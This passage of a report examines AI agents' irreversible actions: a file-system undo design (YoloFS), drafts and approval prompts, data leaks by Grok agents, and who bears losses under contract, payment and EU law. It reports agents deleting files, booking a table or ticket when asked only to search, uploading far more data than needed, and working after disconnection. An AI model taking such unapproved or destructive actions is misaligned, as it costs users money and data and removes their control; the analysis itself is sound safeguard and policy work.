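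The researchers recorded how hard it was to recover, where the report made this clear:

| Outcome | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Easy to recover, for example from version control | 31% |
| Recoverable with a lot of work, for example from backups | 29% |
| Some data lost for good | 17% |
| All the affected data lost for good | 23% |

People seldom post about files they restored quickly, so the true share of permanent losses is probably well below 40%. Still, the cases show the limits of version control, the usual safeguard. It restores only work that the developer had already saved to it, and 42% of the reports involved harm outside the project folder, such as to personal documents or system files.

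The team's proposed solution is a file system called YoloFS, which keeps track of an agent's changes whatever command caused them. It works like this:

1. The agent's changes go into a holding area, and the original files stay as they were.
2. After each command, the agent can see which files changed. If it finds something unexpected, it can return to an earlier snapshot and try another way.
3. When the agent reaches for a sensitive file, the system can ask the user, who can adjust the access rules as the work goes on.
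4. At the end, the user reviews the changes and decides whether to make them permanent.

In the earlier test where agents deleted a forgotten file of passwords, YoloFS would have kept the original until the user accepted the deletion. The user would have had to notice one file name in a list, but not judge every command in advance.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive side effect. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent mistook the changes for part of the job and left them in place, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents with YoloFS matched the usual 99% success rate and needed fewer responses from the user.

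The results are promising, but the test was small and built by the system's own designers. The three failures deserve the most attention because they resemble the mistakes that automated reviewers make. The agent could detect exactly what had changed, but not that the user wouldn't want it. The user's final review is then the only protection, and a tired user can accept a list of changes as quickly as a permission prompt. Still, reviewing changes afterward lets the user judge what has happened instead of predicting what a command will do.

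YoloFS can't undo everything. Leaks of secrets accounted for 17% of the harmful operations in the study, and restoring a file doesn't help once an attacker has copied a password. The system therefore has to block sensitive reads in advance. It also covers only files, so it can't hold back an email or a change to a database on another company's server.

### Messages, payments and private data

When an action has reached other people, "undo" usually means repairing some of the damage, for example by sending a correction. A shop may refund a purchase, but the refund may take days and won't help a traveller who missed a flight because the money had been spent on the wrong car.

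Exposure of private data is even harder to undo, because deleting a copy can't reverse access that has already happened. Grok Build, a coding agent from the same company (then called SpaceXAI), uploaded far more of its users' data than it needed. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) describes a test in which the agent sent 5.1 gigabytes for a task that required 192 kilobytes, about 26,000 times as much as it needed. The company wiped the data, and Musk promised that nothing would remain, but it was still unclear how long the company had stored the data and whether anyone had looked at it.

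A leak inside an office raises the same problem. *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) reports that Grok Bot exposed chief executive Shane Mac's bank balances and spending to his colleagues after several agents shared one cloud computer. Removing the message would have kept others from reading it, but colleagues who had already seen it would still know what it said.

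### Drafts, delays and trial runs

When an action can't be undone, the next best option is to delay the step that makes it permanent. For example, Grok Bot prepares outgoing emails and Slack messages as drafts by default, and the user checks the recipients and text before pressing "Send". If an attached file changes after the bot prepares the draft, the email doesn't go out and the draft card reopens, so the user can't approve one version and send another.

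Users can turn off drafts for a bot from a menu on any of its drafts. The bot then sends messages directly, subject to an automated check. Like OpenAI's button for low-risk actions, this option appears when the user is most impatient. Emails that a routine writes from the bot's own address still remain drafts, which is a good exception because there may be nobody at the keyboard when the routine runs.

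Users can also lose the chance to stop a purchase. Grok Bot can show an order card with the shop, the items and the total, and wait for the user to pay. But SpaceXSI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* explains that the bot can also fill in a saved payment card at checkout without asking for approval each time. SpaceXSI tells users who want to approve every payment not to save a payment card, so they have to give up that convenience to keep the chance to object.

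If the user does nothing, a delayed message is sent but a draft is not. Grok Bot treats approval requests from background work like drafts. If the user doesn't answer within 30 minutes, the request expires and the bot doesn't act. That is safer for an unexpected payment, but it could mean that a customer never gets a routine reply.

The right delay depends on when the user is likely to notice a mistake and how soon the message has to arrive. Waiting an hour to send the email to Dana would do no harm if the agent wrote it on Wednesday afternoon, but the email would arrive too late if the agent wrote it at five to nine on Thursday. A delay protects the user only if they get a notice and can cancel from wherever they are.

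A trial run lets the user see the result before anything becomes permanent, but some features with similar names don't work that way. Grok Bot has a "Test" button for routines, but Cursor warns that a test performs real work and can change files or call connected apps. Someone who tests a routine for chasing unpaid invoices could therefore send real reminders to customers.

A proper trial run of the airport trip would find a car, write the email and work out the new meeting time without booking, sending or moving anything. The user would see all three results on one screen and could correct the seven o'clock pickup before accepting them. The car may no longer be available a few minutes later, so the software would have to check again and go back to the user if the time or price had changed.

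## Who answers for an action the user never approved?

Someone has to bear the loss when an agent's action can't be undone. *Your AI assistant is acting in your name* (Vogel, 2026) recounts a Forbes report about Jason Yeh, an investor who asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. Instinct booked a table instead, leaving him with a $200 cancellation fee he had never approved.

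The rules that assign such losses also affect how often agents ask for approval, because a company that pays for few of its agent's mistakes gains little from preventing them. These rules fairly clearly favour sellers and banks, but are much less clear about the company that made the agent.

### Agency law and software

Courts have long applied agency law to people who act on behalf of others. An agent's acts bind the principal (the person the agent acts for) if the principal authorized them. They can also bind the principal if the principal's own conduct made the agent appear to have authority. If a shop has let an employee order stock for years and then privately forbids it, a supplier who doesn't know this can usually still enforce the employee's next order. The shop can then claim its loss from the employee.

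Software is not an agent in this legal sense, because agency is a relationship between persons in which the agent agrees to act for the principal and owes them loyalty. A program can't agree to anything, owe a duty or pay damages. A customer whose software buys the wrong ticket therefore can't sue it as they could a human travel agent, and has to find a person or company behind it.

Suppose a user types, "Find me a flight to Denver in March for under $700", and the agent buys a non-refundable ticket for $640. The user asked only for a search. The user could try to recover the money from the airline, the bank or the AI company.

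### The claim against the airline

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, is the main US text on contracts made by software. Every state except New York has adopted this model law, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14 allows two parties' programs to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The official comments describe such a program as a tool and generally make the person who uses it responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw software that could learn and act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the act's definition of these programs if it arrived.

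The airline therefore has a strong case, because it received an ordinary booking with the right name and a working card. The user's best reply is that the Act removes only one objection, the lack of human review, and leaves the rest to ordinary contract law. The federal E-SIGN Act similarly upholds contracts made by software only if the software's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. A user who asked for a search can argue that this purchase was not attributable to them. The airline would answer that the user connected a payment card to software that could buy things.

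Section 10 of the model law looks more promising, because it lets an individual get out of a mistaken order if the software gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The parties cannot waive this right by contract. The individual must report the mistake promptly, return whatever they received and not have benefited from it.

But the section covers only a person's own error in dealing with someone else's software. It would help a traveller who typed the wrong date into an airline's booking bot that offered no confirmation page. The Denver user made no such error, and the software that went wrong was the user's own. The comments leave mistakes by software mostly to the general law of mistake, which rarely releases a buyer unless the seller knew or should have known that something was wrong. The airline might notice a mistaken order for 40 tickets but would have no reason to question an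 order for one.

The airline's website probably showed a confirmation page, and the agent clicked through it. The drafters recommended such pages so that a person could catch an error before placing the order. When an agent places the order, the buyer never sees this safeguard, even though the seller provided it.

A US rule on airline bookings may help more. Airlines must offer either a free 24-hour hold on a fare or free cancellation within 24 hours, if the customer books directly at least a week before departure. With free cancellation, the user could get back all $640, but if the agent reports its purchases in a weekly summary, the user could learn of the booking too late. In the EU, the usual 14-day right to cancel an online purchase doesn't cover passenger transport. Freshfields, a law firm, says existing EU law doesn't specifically address automated contracts, apart from a narrow provision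 in the Data Act.

### The claim against the bank

If the user paid by debit card, the claim depends on whether the payment was "unauthorised" under Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by someone the consumer gave the card or other means of access, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person may no longer use it.

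That exclusion applies even when the person exceeds what the consumer allowed. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that handles payment disputes for merchants, explains that under the regulator's official reading, a consumer is fully liable when a relative borrows their card and exceeds the agreed limit.

It is less clear how the exclusion applies to software, because Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, in the text reproduced by Lexaris. There are at least three ways to read the Denver purchase:

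| Who initiated the payment | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The user, with a tool | Authorised, so the user bears the $640 |
| The AI company, using card details the user supplied | Authorised until the user tells the bank otherwise, so the user bears the $640 |
| Software that is neither a human being nor an organisation | The definition doesn't fit, and the answer is uncertain |

Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's analysis, treats the question as largely settled against the user. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) is more cautious, saying consumers "may be liable for mistakes their agents make", though the association represents banks, which benefit from that reading. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) raises the possibility that banks will instead end up paying for agents' mistakes, and notes that the rule also treats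 an "incorrect" transfer as an error. That argument looks weak here, since the bank sent the right amount to the right airline. Chargeflow found no guidance from the federal consumer finance regulator in November 2026.

If the payment counted as unauthorised, a user who reported it within two business days would lose at most $50 and get back at least $590. A user who reported it later, but within 60 days of the statement, would lose up to $500 and get back at least $140. If the payment counted as authorised, the user would get nothing back under this rule.

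Users who disconnect an agent should therefore tell their bank as well as the AI company. Vogel describes a tester who received a summary of her inbox from Instinct hours after disconnecting her account. If a payment agent kept working after being disconnected, the exclusion could leave users liable until they told the bank. They might have a better claim in a case of prompt injection, because they never gave the card to the attacker who caused the purchase.

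Credit cards come under another US rule, Regulation Z. A payment is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. Cardholders can also dispute goods they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, and in practice the merchant bears the loss if they win. That right may not help here, because the airline delivered the ticket the agent ordered.

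Card networks add their own rules. Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026), in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*, date Visa's framework for agent payments to 18 April 2026. According to Chargeflow, the October edition makes the cardholder responsible for anything an agent provider does. It also requires providers to use only criteria the cardholder has set and to keep order confirmations available for at least 120 days.

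Visa says its rules govern the banks that take part in its system, so a cardholder is not directly a party to them. The rules can't remove a cardholder's statutory rights, but they could affect how a bank handles a dispute. In the Denver case, the provider may have broken the rule about criteria. Visa could disqualify the provider for a breach, but the user might still not get a refund.

Protection also depends on how the agent pays. The Consumer Bankers Association points out that the major card networks voluntarily go further than US law by charging cardholders nothing for unauthorised payments. Newer payment methods, such as stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency), may have fewer protections, and an agent looking for the lowest price might choose them. The user could then save a few dollars but lose a right to dispute the payment.

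Under the EU's Payment Services Directive of 2015, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented in the form agreed with the bank. Otherwise the bank must refund it, though the payer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if somebody misused a lost or stolen card. A user who asked an agent only to search could argue that they never consented to a purchase. They are probably in a better position than a user in the US, because the directive doesn't expressly exclude payments made by someone who was given the card. But the bank could reply that the user gave the agent a general permission to pay, or that sharing login details was gross negligence, which can make the payer liable for the whole loss.

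The UK's rules are similar. In July 2026 the Treasury asked whether agent payments require changes to the rules on consent and liability. The consultation closed on 6 October, and Chargeflow had found no published response by mid-November.

### The claim against the AI company

Goodwin considers the dispute between user and provider the real risk, because US payment statutes don't resolve it. Courts would have to apply general principles case by case, looking at what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. The facts favor the Denver user, since "find" does not normally mean "buy".

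Responsibility is harder to assign when the agent makes a mistake while following the user's instructions. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every condition the user set but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user can argue that any traveller implicitly requires a usable ticket. The provider can argue that the agent followed the instructions, and that no user can list every condition in advance.

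The provider's terms are another obstacle. The US consumer terms in force in 2025 capped what users could recover:

| Company | Cap on liability | Cap for a subscriber paying $20 a month |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $100 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is more | $240 |
| Anthropic | $100 or the last six months' fees, whichever is more | $120 |
| Google | $200 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is more | $240 |

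Even a user who won outright would not recover the full $640 under any of these caps. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms also made users responsible for checking the models' output, but checking is little help once an agent has spent the money. Courts may refuse to enforce such caps, particularly in the EU and the UK, where consumer law restricts unfair terms.

Few people would sue over $240 anyway. If one in ten affected subscribers did and received the full amount, the company would pay an average of $24 for each $640 loss, or just under 4%. In the earlier cost formula, a company that bore the full cost of interruptions would keep a prompt that a careful customer wanted only if it also bore about 28% of the losses. Voluntary refunds and lost subscribers may therefore influence the company more than legal liability does.

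Vogel reports that companies in California can no longer avoid civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The user still has to show that the company did something wrong and that this caused the loss.

In the EU, users may have better protection when an agent deletes their files than when it wastes their money. The revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence and covers the destruction of data that the owner doesn't use for work. If a defective agent erased someone's family photographs, they might be able to claim the cost of recovering them. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as the price of an unwanted ticket.

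### What courts have decided

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt bought tickets after his grandmother died, relying on the airline chatbot's answer that he could claim a bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay. It argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

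The ruling comes from a small-claims tribunal, so it does not bind other courts. It also concerns a company's own chatbot, which gave a customer wrong information but bought nothing. Its principle, that whoever deploys a tool answers for it, could hurt the Denver user, because the airline can argue that the user deployed the assistant. The same principle helps the user against the AI company, because the company built and runs the assistant.

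In a newer case, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose agent can shop in a customer's Amazon account. A federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026, reasoning that the customer's permission to enter the account did not amount to Amazon's permission. An appeals court then put the order on hold. If Amazon's argument prevails, an agent could be acting without authority even when it does what its user wants. The case won't settle who pays for an unwanted purchase, because the dispute is about access.

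### Regulators' guidance

Guidance from consumer authorities is mostly about businesses that use agents to deal with customers. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published its advice on 9 March 2026, according to Taylor Wessing's *CMA publishes guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). The main points, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, are that businesses should monitor their agents with appropriate human oversight, make sure the agents respect customers' statutory rights and don't mislead them, and act quickly when something goes wrong. This would help a customer if a shop's agent wrongly refused them a refund, but it is less useful to somebody whose own assistant made the mistake.

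According to Chargeflow, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said at an event in September 2026 that it was not the time for new laws on AI agents. He also warned companies against using agents to shield themselves from blame. His remarks created no new rule.

The European Commission went further on 11 November, when it proposed the Digital Fairness Act. According to Chargeflow, Article 26 would cover agents that make contracts for consumers. Consumers would choose on first use whether the agent must ask them to confirm every contract, only some, or none. Those who chose only some would set criteria, such as a maximum price, for which purchases need their approval. Consumers could change the setting at any time, and using an agent would not waive their consumer rights. If the provider earned money for proposing a contract or had a conflict of interest, it would have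 to disclose this and get the user's confirmation whatever the setting.

The last requirement covers the right cases, because it would force a question when a commission gives the company a reason not to ask. Making users choose at the start would also weaken the effect of defaults. But the article would leave the validity of the contract to national law, so the airline might still be able to keep the $640. The article also excludes financial services.

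Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal leaves too much responsibility with users. Yan's experiment on permission settings gives her some support, because participants mostly chose to be asked but then approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* summarises an alternative by the legal scholar Christoph Busch, who wants providers to build in protections such as human override and logs of an agent's reasons.

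The Act is only a proposal, and Parliament and the member states may change it. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the Act would apply 12 months after entering into force, with fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover in cases the Commission handles itself.

### The EU's duty of human oversight

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that will not cover most consumer assistants. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behaviour, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action.

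"High-risk" refers to particular uses, not to how much an agent can do without asking. Annex III of the Act lists uses such as credit scoring and hiring, but not shopping. An agent could therefore fall under Article 14 when it ranks job applicants for a recruiter, but it would not when it books the recruiter's holiday.

EU lawmakers postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules in July 2026. According to Chargeflow, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

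### Should the provider or the user pay?

The main argument for making the provider pay is that it can prevent more mistakes than users can. It chooses the defaults, writes the prompts and sees errors across millions of users, whereas each user sees only a few. It can also spread the cost. If one booking in 200 goes wrong and costs $400, as in the airport example, full compensation would add $2 to the average booking. Banking is a partial precedent. The Consumer Bankers Association credits limits on consumers' liability for unauthorised transfers with giving people the confidence to switch from cash and cheques to electronic payments.

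The case for making users pay is that they chose the agent, benefit from its speed and know best what they wanted. If providers paid for every purchase a user called unwanted, some users would claim for purchases they merely regretted. If one satisfied customer in 100 did so, false claims would outnumber genuine ones by about two to one. Providers might also start asking users to approve everything, which would worsen approval fatigue.

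These arguments are strongest for different mistakes. A provider can build an agent that never buys when the user has asked only for a search, and its records should show whether the agent made a purchase. It is reasonable to make the provider pay for that error, and for an agent that ignores a stated limit. If the agent follows clear instructions and the user dislikes the flight it picked, it makes more sense for the user to bear the loss. Goodwin's one-hour connection falls between these cases, though a provider that sells an AI travel agent could fairly be expected to make sure it checks connection times.

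Vogel argues that companies should decide before launch who investigates an agent's unauthorised actions and how users get their money back. This would help most with losses too small to be worth taking to court. Speed also matters, because several of the user's rights expire. She cites the security firm Manifold, which counted 59 incidents involving agents since July 2025 and found that the median incident took 70 days to be discovered. Most of these were not mistaken purchases, but a user who discovered the Denver ticket after 70 days would be far too late to cancel it for free.

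Contract terms and card rules do not help third parties whom an agent harms. If an agent sends a client's medical details to the wrong person, the client has no payment to dispute and has not agreed to the provider's cap on liability. The client might have a claim under privacy or data protection law against the user, the user's employer or the provider, but would first have to find out that the agent sent the details.

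A rule that made providers pay only for unapproved actions would also have to define approval. On 13 November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which, according to Chargeflow, requires users to approve each payment with a biometric check such as Face ID. The check lets the user stop a bad purchase, but it also gives the company evidence that the user agreed to it. A user who approves the Denver ticket by reflex gets no protection from the check and loses the best argument for a refund.

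If any click shifted the loss to the user, companies would have a reason to show many prompts but little reason to make them readable. Goodwin advises providers that a checkbox is not enough, and that their records should establish what the consumer reviewed and authorised. A court could apply the same standard and give less weight to a user's approval of "Continue with booking?" than to approval of "Buy this $640 ticket, which you can't return".
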